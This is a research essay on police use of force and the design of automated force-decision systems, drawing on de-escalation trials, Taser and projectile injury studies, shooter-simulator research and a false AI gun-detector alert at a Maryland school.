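The main evidence comes from a randomised trial in Louisville, Kentucky. In 2019 its police department gave 1,049 officers a two-day course called ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics), which PERF designed for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and don't have a firearm. Officers learn to recognise a crisis, communicate calmly, take a "tactical pause" to plan, and keep a "reactionary gap" by using time and moving position. Keeping this gap is close to the barrier option in the example.

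All the officers were due to take the course, so Robin Engel and colleagues randomised when they took it. They divided nine patrol divisions into three groups, drew lots to decide which group trained first, and compared trained divisions with those still waiting. Randomising individual officers would have been simpler, but Engel told the Police Executive Research Forum that pairing trained officers with untrained ones contaminates the experiment.

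After Louisville police began de-escalation training, the number of people subjected to force fell by about 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%, according to *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations. Louisville police had used force against 458 people in 2018, the year before the training began.

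Engel's team repeated the trial in Indianapolis with a cheaper course that lasted eight hours and had no practice scenarios. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports that 19.6% fewer people had force used against them and 25.2% fewer suffered injuries. Officer injuries did not fall as they had in the earlier trial, but they did not rise significantly either. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) also surveyed the officers. Many of the improvements in attitude had faded four months later, although officers who had used the pause and the gap rated them especially effective. Only 34% of the officers invited to the follow-up survey answered it.

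Two randomised trials with results in the same direction are good evidence by the standards of police research. They don't show which part of the course worked, so better communication may have helped as much as distance and time. The Louisville data record whether somebody was injured but not how badly, and they leave out simple control holds. Fewer uses of force also don't prove that the remaining ones were proportionate. The trials give developers a reason to include distance and delay among a system's options, though they tested only human officers.

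### What k expresses and who should set it

At k = 1, a unit of harm to the man counts the same as a unit of harm to anyone else. A higher k gives him more protection. One way to explain k to a city council is to count mistaken shocks. If officers could only talk or use a Taser, and always fired at the k = 1 threshold, where p is one in six, they would shock five men who were not going to attack for every one who was. At the k = 2 threshold, they would shock two for every one.

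Lazar's example also supports setting k below 1. If a death counts as 100 units and a broken rib as 2, shooting the attacker instead of disarming her averts an extra 40 units of harm to the victim and imposes an extra 98 on her, so the shot passes only if k is about 0.4 or less. Many people would allow it, since she is trying to kill him, but would forbid it if it raised his chances of survival only from 85% to 90%. To get both answers, k has to be between about 0.05 and 0.4.

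Police often don't know whether the person is an attacker. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) distinguishes harming someone who is liable to it from harming someone as the lesser evil, and argues that proportionality works differently in each case. A rule could reflect this with two multipliers. If harm to a real attacker counts half and harm to a harmless man counts double, the Taser passes when compared with talking at p = 0.27 and with the barrier at p = 0.77. But giving less weight to an attacker's harm fits private self-defence better than policing, because officers also have to protect the person they are arresting and may not use force as punishment.

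The value of p and the harm a weapon does are questions of fact that can be tested against evidence, but no experiment can establish the right value of k. Whoever has the authority to make rules on police force, such as a legislature or a city's elected board, should therefore set k and publish it so that people can challenge it in court. A company selling the system has no such authority. San Francisco's supervisors made a comparable decision when they voted on armed robots. Public opinion also needs limits, because a majority might accept a lower k for people it dislikes, which the law cannot allow.

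If nobody sets k, the system will still behave as though it had one. An officer who fires a Taser at p = 0.33, with talking as the only alternative, acts as if k were at most 2. A system trained on many such decisions would learn the trade-off behind them, even though nobody had approved it. A reviewer could not easily recover k from the decisions alone, because an officer who fires early may care little about the man's injuries or may have overestimated the danger.

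### Uncertainty, waiting and rare deaths

The officers do not actually know p. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, which averages 0.2. If they have to act at once, they need only the average, because expected harm rises linearly with p. With k = 1 and no barrier, the Taser causes slightly less expected harm than talking, 3.6 units compared with 4.

But suppose another minute of talking would show which figure was right. The officers would keep talking if it was 0.05, with an expected harm of 1 unit, and fire if it was 0.35, with an expected harm of 4.8 units. The average is 2.9 units, 0.7 less than firing now, so they should wait unless the minute itself adds more than 0.7 units of expected harm. A rule that compares only the immediate effects of each option misses this benefit and will tend to recommend force too early.

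The news would not change their choice if the barrier were available, because the barrier is the best option at both values of p. The barrier also makes waiting safer. Janeé Harteau, then the Minneapolis police chief, summed up the tactic for PERF as "cover plus distance equals time".

Large errors in p do the most damage. Passing on a suspicion as a certainty, as happened in *McCann*, raises p from a modest figure to 1. At k = 1, the Taser then ranks above even the barrier.

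The system also has to repeat the calculation after every action. UNODC notes that further force is unlawful once the need for it has passed, so if a first Taser shock works, a second is no longer justified. PERF teaches officers a five-step decision model that ends with reassessing the situation and, if necessary, starting again.

A small risk of death can also be easy to miss in an average. To use invented figures again, the Taser's 2 units might consist of 1.5 for pain and minor injuries, plus a 1-in-2,000 chance of a death that counts as 1,000 units. If the true risk of death were 1 in 500, the harm imposed would be 3.5 units, and the threshold for choosing the Taser over talking would rise from 0.17 to 0.29. A department that fired Tasers 200 times a year would probably see no deaths in a given year at either rate, so it could not tell from one year's records which was right. A cautious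 designer would assume a rate near the top of the plausible range and set a separate limit on the chance of death.

### When the actor is a machine

So far the 20 units of harm from an attack have included harm to the officers, which drops out when a robot takes their place. Suppose 16 of those units would fall on the officers and 4 on a woman inside the flat. The officers go downstairs and send up a robot with a Taser and a loudspeaker. If the robot only talks through the loudspeaker, the expected harm is 4p. If the Taser reduces the risk by the same proportion as before, using it lowers that to 1.6p but imposes 2 units on the man. The Taser therefore averts 2.4p, so at k = 1 it passes only when p reaches 0.83, compared with 0.17 for officers standing in the doorway. If nobody else is in the flat, the Taser averts no harm to any person and never passes.

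Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) examines how robots that take officers out of danger might change the legal meaning of reasonable force. Under the comparison rule, the legal standard should become stricter. A machine can wait longer than an officer, because waiting puts nobody at risk unless the suspect threatens someone else.

Police might reply that somebody has to arrest the man eventually, so the danger to officers is only postponed. That is sometimes true, and the calculation should then include the later danger. But by then the officers may have more information and better equipment, and the man may have calmed down.

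The missing term can also mislead developers. A machine trained to copy officers' decisions would learn thresholds that reflect their fear of being stabbed, and would use force to protect an officer who isn't there. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, the robotics scholar Peter Asaro (2016) thinks a designer might manage to build a system that recognises a gesture of surrender, but that programming the legal rules on force would be much harder. He calls on researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violent force.

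### Harms to different people

Many people would object that a bruise to one person and a death to another have no common unit. Putting them on one scale can give ugly results. If a death counts as 1,000 units and a bruise as 1, then 1,001 bruises are worse than one death.

Lazar weights harm according to who suffers it, which answers part of the objection. Suppose a defender can shoot an attacker in the arm, or shoot her in the leg and risk hitting a bystander. He should aim for the arm even if the leg shot would do less total harm, because the bystander has done nothing to become a target. These weights don't solve the problem of the bruises, but a designer could solve it by not letting any number of minor injuries add up to a death.

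Refusing to use a common scale also doesn't avoid the choice, because whoever fires the Taser, or decides not to, accepts one person's risk in place of another's. The scale often doesn't need to be exact. For example, at p = 0.5 the Taser passes against the barrier only if k is below about 0.56, so everyone who gives the man's injuries at least equal weight will reject it. Where reasonable values of k lead to different answers, the system could report the disagreement and leave the decision to a human.

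### Limits fixed in advance

A rule will also be applied to cases that its writers did not foresee. The man in the doorway may be deaf, or his sister may be on her way up the stairs and able to calm him in a minute. A program without these facts will still calculate an answer from the ones it has. Noble Wray, a former police chief then working on policing reform at the Justice Department, told PERF that officers sometimes have to make the right decision without a "bright line rule".

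A designer can still fix some limits in advance because they hold in almost any circumstances. One is the ban on shooting a fugitive who poses no grave threat to life, which the European Court of Human Rights applied in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005). If the designer writes this ban as a constraint, the system rules out shooting before it compares the remaining options. A badly chosen k or an inflated estimate of the harm the fugitive might do by escaping then can't lead the system to choose it.

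Police have long experience with such constraints. In 1972 New York's police department banned shooting at moving vehicles unless someone was using deadly force by means other than the vehicle. Its officers were then involved in nearly 1,000 shooting incidents a year, according to PERF. The number fell by 33% in 1973 and has recently been below 100 a year, while deaths and injuries among officers have also declined. New York changed in many other ways over those decades, so the ban can't explain the whole fall. The first-year drop is stronger evidence, but it is still only a before-and-after comparison.

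Constraints can also go wrong. Read literally, New York's rule would stop an officer from shooting a driver who was running people down on a pavement. Police departments can write an exception for that case, but each exception brings back some of the judgment the rule was meant to replace. An officer facing such a driver can break the rule and explain why afterwards, but software that treats the rule as a hard limit will not shoot. Whoever writes the limit therefore has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

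## What less-lethal weapons do and how they fail

The doorway calculation used fixed numbers for the Taser: 2 units of harm from the shock, and a reduction in the harm of an attack from 20 units to 8. A real shock might leave the man with two small puncture wounds, cause a fall that fractures his skull, or only make him angry. To compare options, a system needs a distribution of harm for each weapon, meaning the chance of each outcome. That distribution depends on the range, the body part hit, the person's health, the number of shocks or shots, and the surroundings.

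Injury data don't support a fixed ranking like those in force continua. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) pooled 19 studies of real police encounters, mostly American. The table gives the average share of people injured, weighted by the number of incidents in each study.

| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
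|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Taser or similar weapon | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

Physical force is the worst option in one column and the third worst in the other. The Taser's average is 24.5%, but individual studies range from 0 to 75.6%. Some of that spread comes from how the studies define injury, since two explicitly excluded dart puncture wounds and most others are unclear about whether they counted them. The percentages also count a bruise the same as a broken hip.

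### Where a projectile hits

Kinetic impact projectiles, which injure people by striking them, include rubber and plastic bullets, foam-tipped sponge rounds and bean bag rounds (cloth bags of metal pellets). *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed literature from 1990 to mid-2017 and found 26 usable studies covering 1,984people. Of these people, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Among survivors, 71% of injuries were classed as "severe", meaning they needed professional medical care, as a cut that needs stitches would.

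The risk of permanent harm depended heavily on which body part was hit. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 limb injuries (about 0.9%) caused permanent disability. The article misprints the limb figure as 0.009%, and a system that used that number would underestimate the risk of permanent disability from leg shots by a factor of about 100.

Suppose officers aim at people's legs, and 1 hit in 100 strikes an eye instead. If the published proportions applied to every hit, the eye hit would add 0.84 expected cases of permanent disability, and the 99 leg hits would add 0.94 in total. An estimate that assumed every shot landed where the officer aimed would leave out nearly half of the expected disabling injuries.

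Haar and colleagues point out that many of these projectiles leave the barrel as fast as live ammunition, so they can kill at close range, but from further away they drift off target. For sponge rounds, *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), a follow-up review from two human rights organisations, gives a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres and a maximum of 50, so an officer in a stairwell would always be too close. The review also found conflicting instructions for different weapons, with some recommending aiming at the torso and others at the lower legs.

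A projectile's energy is a poor guide to the injury it causes. A 1977 US Army study tested rubber balls roughly an inch across and set a threshold for severe damage at 90 foot-pounds, about 120 joules. A pellet of the metal birdshot that Indian police use carries about 8 joules as it leaves the gun, yet it can penetrate an eye at more than 50 metres because its energy is concentrated on a tiny area. At the muzzle, the pellet has about five times as much energy per square centimetre of cross-section as an inch-wide rubber ball carrying 120 joules. Researchers have not yet established how much energy it takes to destroy someone's sight, so *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* calls for eye specialists to help evaluate these weapons.

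### Injuries without a count of shots

To estimate the risk of a shot, a system needs the number of shots as well as the number of injuries. Studies of projectiles rarely have the number of shots, because doctors only see the people who come to them. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 injured patients who came to one hospital during 48 hours of protests, but nobody knows how many shots missed or left a bruise that the person treated at home.

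Pooling such studies keeps their bias. Haar and colleagues counted 53 deaths among 1,984 people, a death rate of about 3%. But 17 of the deaths come from one forensic series that included only people who had died, and without it the rate is 1.8%. Similarly, 154 of the 300 permanent disabilities come from one series of eye patients, all of whom had lasting damage. Even the 1.8% is a share of published casualties, so the risk per shot could be far lower. Haar and colleagues say their data do not allow a precise estimate of how common these injuries are.

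Although case series can overstate the danger of each shot, they probably undercount injuries overall. *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* notes that many people avoid hospital because of the cost or because they fear for their safety.

Injury totals also depend on the mix of weapons. The follow-up review covered 19 newer studies of 2,190 people injured or killed, including 12 deaths. Eye injuries rose from 310 in the earlier review to 1,575. But metal birdshot in Kashmir accounts for 1,669 of the 2,190 people, and metal projectiles caused all 12 deaths. A system with a single "rubber bullets" category would average the risks of foam-tipped rounds with those of birdshot, which is hunting ammunition.

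The number of people exposed is even harder to find for tear gas. *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People* (2023), by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, counts more than 119,000 people injured by chemical irritants at protests since 2015 and at least 2,190 injured by projectiles. The first total is about 54 times the second, but a cloud of gas can reach hundreds of people while a rubber bullet usually hits one, so the injury rate per exposure might well be higher for rubber bullets. A count of exposures would also have to separate gas used outdoors from gas used indoors, where it lingers.

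### Deaths after ordinary force

*This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) describes how the Associated Press spent three years compiling the largest count of American deaths after police used force other than shooting. Reporters filed roughly 7,000 requests for records and included a death only if primary documents, usually government records, confirmed it. They found 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021, about 270 of which appeared in none of three well-known databases. Access to records varied so much that they could confirm only one death in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, which has 1.6 million people, the same number as in Philadelphia, Mississippi, which has 7,000.

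The most common kinds of force in these cases were Tasers and holding someone face down. A face-down hold requires no weapon, and a continuum would usually place it below a Taser. Officers may use it more often, and the AP had no count of uses, so its frequency among the deaths doesn't prove that it is more dangerous. Policing experts still have reason to worry about it, because a person pinned on their chest for too long, or under too much weight, can stop breathing.

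*Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) reports that medical officials named the police as a cause or contributing factor in about half of the deaths it covers. In many others, officials blamed drugs or existing illness without mentioning that police had used significant force. A system that learned the risk of death from these official rulings would repeat their omissions, but one that attributed every death to force would also be wrong, because some people had taken fatal overdoses.

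Dunklin also reports that people in a medical, mental health or drug emergency were particularly vulnerable, even to light force. Police often meet people because of such an emergency. If the neighbour called because the man in the doorway is in crisis, there is reason to expect more harm from a Taser than the average figure suggests.

Most research on how Tasers affect the body involves people in good physical condition. Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues (2021), in *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, reviewed 33 studies and found no good evidence of harm to health beyond superficial dart wounds in some cases. Most participants were fit volunteers, many of them police officers. In 30 of the studies, nobody received more than 15 seconds of current, and researchers often attached clips instead of firing darts. Axon, the manufacturer, at least partly funded 17 of the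 studies. Baliatsas and colleagues thought this evidence was unlikely to represent real encounters.

Small experiments can't rule out rare deaths either. If 1,000 people are shocked and none dies, the risk of death could still be as high as about 1 in 330, because the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. Ruling out the 1-in-500 risk from the doorway example would require shocking about 1,500 people without a death, and those people would have to resemble the ones police shock. Axon's guidance describes the Taser as safe for healthy, sober adults who are not elderly or pregnant and have no psychiatric disorders, if the shock lasts only a few seconds and hits certain parts of the body.

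*The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022) draws on police reports and was written by British doctors and defence scientists. It concludes that the weapon is relatively safe when police use it lawfully, but notes that it may have contributed to a small number of deaths. This is compatible with the AP's findings if the risk is very small for most people and much larger for a few.

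Repeated shocks add to the risk. According to Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, most breaches of safety guidelines in the AP's cases involved face-down pinning or repeated Taser shocks. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025) say in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* that a Taser fired from a drone may have to deliver current for longer, presumably because no officer is close enough to handcuff the person. Evidence about an officer's five-second shock would then be a poor basis for estimating the drone's harm.

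### When a Taser doesn't work

In March 2016, neighbours of Phil Grenon, a mentally ill 76-year-old in Burlington, Vermont, called the police because he was shouting threats through the walls. He came to his door with a knife in each hand. An officer fired a Taser without effect as Grenon slammed the door. Police then tied the door shut with a rope and waited, with Grenon alone inside and able to hurt only himself.

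After almost four hours the officers went in and found Grenon standing silently in the shower. They fired pepper balls at the wall above him, which barely affected him but left the officers coughing. Then they tried a Taser from three or four feet away. Grenon screamed, pulled out a dart and came at them with the knives. A second officer's Taser failed too, and another officer shot him dead. The police chief, Brandon del Pozo, later said the plan stopped working the moment they fired the Taser.

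*When Tasers Fail* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019), an APM Reports investigation, explains what probably went wrong. A Taser fires two darts that spread apart as they fly, and current has to pass between them through enough muscle to make the person lose control. Axon recommends a gap of at least 12 inches. The darts from the X2, the model used in Burlington, separate at an angle of 7 degrees and must travel about 9 feet to get that far apart. From three or four feet, they would land only about 4 to 6 inches apart, enough to hurt Grenon but not to disable him. Thick or loose clothing can also stop the current.

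Axon's training slides gave a preferred Taser range of 7 to 15 feet. At the doorway, an officer two metres (6.6 feet) away would be slightly too close, and one six metres (20 feet) away would be too far. In New York and Fort Worth, where police recorded the distance of each shot, about three-quarters were at 7 feet or less. In 2018 Axon released a model with a wider angle between the probes that works from about 4 feet, so a system also needs to know which Taser the officer has.

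Officers in 12 large cities rated their Tasers effective 55% to 80% of the time, whereas Axon's chief executive had claimed 80% to 95%. The cities' figures aren't comparable with each other. If an officer fires three times and only the last shot works, Los Angeles records a success rate of 33% and New York records 100%. Axon objects that such data may omit cases in which someone gave in at the sight of a Taser. That is a reasonable objection to using the figures to measure how useful Tasers are, but a system that decides whether to fire one still needs an estimate of how often firing works.

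*Tased, then shot* (Caputo, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019), also by APM's reporters, reviewed nearly 3,000 fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 and found 258 in which a Taser had first failed to subdue the person. In 106 of them, the person became more violent after the shock. We can't apply that proportion to Taser failures in general, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fatal shooting. These deaths averaged 86 a year, which is well under 1% of Taser uses, since American police use Tasers on tens of thousands of people a year.

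The officers would probably have shot some of these people even if they had not had a Taser. Grenon's case is different because he was contained, and the officers could have left the door closed and kept waiting instead of using the Taser.

### Replacing worse force and adding new force

A Taser can change an encounter even if nobody fires it. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with the City of London Police in 2016–2017 that compared shifts when some officers openly carried Tasers with shifts when none did. Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often, and their colleagues without Tasers used it 19% more often. The rate across the whole police force rose by 23%, while complaints fell.

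Officers fired a Taser only twice in this trial, which also counted handcuffing and restraint as force, so Taser shocks can't account for the increase. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers attribute it to a "weapons effect", in which the sight of the weapon makes people more aggressive and officers respond in kind. Officers might also have become more willing to step in because they had a Taser. The trial measures the combined effect of carrying the weapon and can't separate these causes. The increase probably didn't come from dispatchers sending the Taser officers to more dangerous calls, because that should have given their colleagues quieter shifts, and those colleagues used more force too.

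The finding about assaults is much weaker. Ariel and colleagues report that assaults on officers doubled, but the Police Federation, which represents officers, pointed out that the numbers were small. PoliticsHome reports six assaults compared with three, in a study of 5,981 incidents. Nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The Federation also argued that the City of London, with fewer than 700 officers, is an unusual place to police.

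Other studies found fewer injuries after police adopted Tasers. In the comparisons Nielsen and colleagues collected, the public's risk of injury was 30% to 78% lower than before adoption or than in agencies without Tasers. However, Lee and colleagues found that sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as common after adoption as before. Such deaths are rare, so that ratio could be unstable, but death is the most serious outcome. None of these results includes shootings.

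Both sets of findings can be true because a Taser reduces harm when it replaces something worse, such as a baton, and increases it when officers would otherwise have used no force. Nielsen and colleagues' review shows how much the result depends on the alternative. Three of four studies found that people shocked with Tasers were 65% to 87% less likely to be injured than people subjected to any other kind of force. Terrill and Paoline compared Tasers with physical force alone and found injuries 65% more likely with the Taser.

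Suppose officers wrestle 100 people a year and injure 60 of them. They then get Tasers, which injure a quarter of the people they hit. Officers use Tasers instead of wrestling in 40 cases, and also use them on 80 people they would previously have talked to.

| Invented numbers | Uses of force | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Before Tasers | 100 | 60 |
| After: remaining struggles | 60 | 36 |
| After: Taser instead of a struggle | 40 | 10 |
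| After: Taser instead of talking | 80 | 20 |
| After: total | 180 | 66 |

The share of people injured falls from 60% to 37%, but the number of injuries rises. With fewer than 56 added uses, the number would have fallen too. The injury rates assumed here are close to the averages from all the studies that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed. In the higher-quality studies, the Taser is on average only slightly safer than a struggle, so about seven added uses would cancel the benefit of 40 replacements. Real cases are harder to compare because the people officers shock differ from those they wrestle.

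The balance also depends on what officers already carry. Most British officers don't carry guns, so Tasers have fewer chances to replace lethal force there than in the United States. A developer can't assume that the City of London result or the findings of the American injury studies apply everywhere.

### Treating "less-lethal" as a fixed cost

The figures in the doorway example fit a Taser that stops an attack completely 60% of the time and otherwise has no effect on it. That rate is within the range the 12 cities reported. A system could store this success rate and the harm of 2 units as fixed properties of the weapon. The next table shows what happens if they vary. As before, p is the probability of an attack, and k is 1.

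| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance the Taser works | Average harm to the man | Taser passes against talking if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 2 | 0.17 |
| Officer too close | 30% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Man with heart disease | 60% | 5 | 0.42 |
| Both | 30% | 5 | 0.83 |

At p = 0.3, a system with fixed values would allow the Taser in all four situations and be wrong in three. Failures that provoke people raise the threshold further. If one failure in ten made a harmless man attack, the threshold in the original example would rise from 0.17 to 0.22. Officers often won't know whether someone has a heart condition, so the system should average over the people they are likely to meet instead of assuming a healthy volunteer.

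American legislators have been arguing over a definition that could encourage this mistake. H.R. 2189, the Law-Enforcement Innovate to De-Escalate Act, would remove "less-than-lethal projectile devices" from the federal definition of a firearm. In the version the House of Representatives debated on 12 February (Congressional Record, 2026), a device would qualify if its makers designed and intended it for use in a way unlikely to cause death or serious injury, and if it could not fire ordinary ammunition, take common firearm magazines or shoot anything faster than 500 feet per second. Like the drone bills, the bill relies heavily on what the designers intended.

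The speed limit does not cap a projectile's weight or energy. At 500 feet per second, a 45-gram projectile, about the weight of the pellets in a bean bag round, would carry around 520 joules, more than four times the Army's threshold for severe damage. The clause on design and intent might exclude such a device, but the bill does not require injury testing to determine whether it does. The bill also exempts from the tax listed devices that exceed 500 feet per second but meet the rest of the definition.

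Federal law treats a Taser as a firearm if it uses an explosive propellant, and Wisconsin's definition of deadly force includes firing a firearm. Scott Fitzgerald, the Wisconsin Republican who led the debate for the bill's supporters, objected that an officer who uses such a Taser could therefore face the liability that goes with a shooting, however little harm it did. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat who opposed the bill, replied that courts already distinguish Taser use from shootings and that supporters had not produced a single case of the problem. He also said that Tasers had contributed to more than 500 deaths, but this figure, again, comes without the total number of Taser uses needed to calculate a rate.

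Fitzgerald's objection applies equally to using the new label as an estimate of harm. A Taser would stay in the same class whether an officer fired it once at a healthy man ten feet away or repeatedly at a 76-year-old in a shower.

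## Reading threat from incomplete evidence

The doorway calculation depended on p, the probability that the man is about to make a serious attack. No sensor measures p, so a system has to estimate it in steps from cameras, microphones and reports, and each step adds its own errors.

An AI system assessing a threat first has to recognise objects and acts, such as a knife or a raised arm. It then has to link them to the right people, because the person shouting threats may not be the one holding the knife. Next it has to infer intent, since a man with a kitchen knife may have been cooking. Finally, it has to estimate how likely serious harm is within a stated time, assuming the officers stay where they are. The estimate needs that assumption because an officer who steps within reach may provoke an attack.

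Suppose there is a 30% chance that the man's hidden hand holds a knife, and that he has a 20% chance of attacking within a minute if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. With these invented figures, the probability of an attack within a minute is p = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.07. If a perfect detector found a knife, p would rise only to 0.2, so software that treated a knife as a certain attack would overstate the danger fivefold.

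Officers go through the same steps, and researchers have studied their mistakes for much longer than they have studied those of machines.

### What officers hear before they arrive

In Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), 306 serving officers took part in a randomised firearms-simulator experiment. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. Every officer heard a call about a possible trespasser peering into windows. Some then heard an update that he "appears to be holding a gun", and others that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone". On the screen, a man with his hand in his jacket pocket suddenly pulled out either a phone or a gun and pointed it at the officer.

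The University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) gives the results for the officers who saw the phone:

| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He appears to have a gun | 62% |
| He appears to be on a phone | 6% |

Each percentage comes from roughly 50 officers, so it could easily be off by a dozen points, but chance is a poor explanation for a 34-point gap. When there was a gun, every officer fired, whatever they had heard. Taylor noticed that those expecting a phone were slower to fire, so a wrong report of a phone could also endanger an officer.

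It makes sense for officers to use the dispatcher's report, and an accurate one sharply reduced their errors. But most officers who heard the false report shot, even though it was hedged with the word "appears".

A caller's doubt can also disappear before the dispatcher speaks to officers. Gillooly (2019) recalls taking an emergency call from a driver who thought she had seen a gun sticking out of a man's waistband but had not had a good look. Gillooly had to classify the call as either "suspicious person" or "man with gun", the highest priority, which sends several police units with lights and sirens. Neither category could record the driver's uncertainty. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), estimate from a Guardian database that in 55% of police shootings, dispatchers had told officers whether the person was armed.

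Officers miss real threats as well. Tactical Science's *decision making under fire* summarises an experiment in which 39 officers faced 233 simulated encounters that required deadly force. They handled about 45% correctly, but the suspect shot first in nearly 30% and they fired too soon in 9%. In a dark scene where a screwdriver could pass for a weapon, more than a third fired too soon. Tuning a detector only to avoid false alarms would not address the cases in which the suspect shot first.

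Officers who make correct decisions tend to be looking in the right place. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes elite officers who increased their fixations on the object in a suspect's hand from 18% to 71% when they correctly shot an armed person. A chest-mounted camera points wherever the officer's chest points, so at a doorway it might show mostly door frame.

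### Shooter tasks and the street

Much of the laboratory research uses the first-person shooter task, which Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced in 2002. People see pictures of men holding a gun or a harmless object and press "shoot" or "don't shoot". *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that the way racial bias appears depends on the deadline. With 630 milliseconds to answer, people shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to appear in response times instead, and people take longer to decide against shooting an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white man.

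Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 studies and found that people were more likely to shoot Black targets, as KBIA (2015) reported. However, *Pulling away from the trigger* found a racial difference only for armed targets.

Researchers disagree about whether these results carry over to police work. Most participants are civilians who press buttons and know nothing about the target until he appears. Johnson and colleagues found no racial bias in police officers' decisions to shoot. Civilians also showed no bias when told the target's race beforehand. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, James, James and Vila (2016) used realistic video simulators and found that officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, the opposite of the usual result.

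In a larger simulator study, however, 659 Milwaukee officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, *Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, 2025). A post on the Replication Index blog, *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), puts the ratio at about 1.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.0 to 2.0. The post also criticises the researchers for not reconciling this result, which is based on data they collected in 2017, with 2019 papers in which some of them played down racial disparities.

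The Milwaukee result deserves some caution because the researchers had not predicted it, and they say differences in how suspects behaved within particular scenarios may partly explain it. The scenario and the suspect's behaviour affected decisions more than race did.

Officers in that study fired in 53% of trials, whereas very few real encounters end in a shooting. In *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, making guns rarer in the task generally reduced mistaken shootings but increased racial bias in responses to armed targets. In *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects*, officers stopped showing bias after extensive training in which race was unrelated to weapons. However, CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops’ decision to shoot* (2021) reports that putting a load on people's working memory eliminated the benefit of practice.

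These experiments can't establish the error rate in real encounters, but they show that an error rate measured in a test may not hold if the deadline, the share of people who are armed or the level of distraction changes. Software's measured error rate may also not hold when these conditions change.

### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a detector that catches 95% of imminent attacks and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless encounters. Police use it in 100,000 encounters of one of two kinds:

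| Invented numbers | Attack in 1 encounter in 1,000 | Attack in 1 encounter in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent attacks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 4,750 |
| False alerts | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 4.5% | 71% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Where attacks are rare, there are so many harmless encounters that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces far more false alerts than there are real attacks. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 1 harmless encounter in 1,000, about half the alerts in the first column would still be false.

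Under the rule from the doorway example with k = 1, an alert that implies a 4.5% probability of a threat is enough to justify moving behind a barrier, which requires 2%, but far short of the 17% needed to justify firing a Taser instead of talking. At 71%, the rule favors the Taser over talking but still favors the barrier over the Taser. A false alarm therefore does little damage if officers respond by stepping back, and a great deal if they draw their guns.

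On 20 October 2025, an AI gun detector made by Omnilert flagged a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed police arrived even though the alert had already been cancelled (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Four students who sued in November 2026 allege that officers drew guns, ordered them to their knees and handcuffed them. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that, according to the complaint, the software's confidence was 90% and Omnilert's human reviewers forwarded the image without spotting the mistake. No court has tested these claims.

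Matthews reports that the district had connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alert in ten years, the district would still get about 700 a year, or two a day. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that another school had switched off a different system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. But *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. To judge that system, a school board would also need to know how many false alerts it gave and how many guns it missed.

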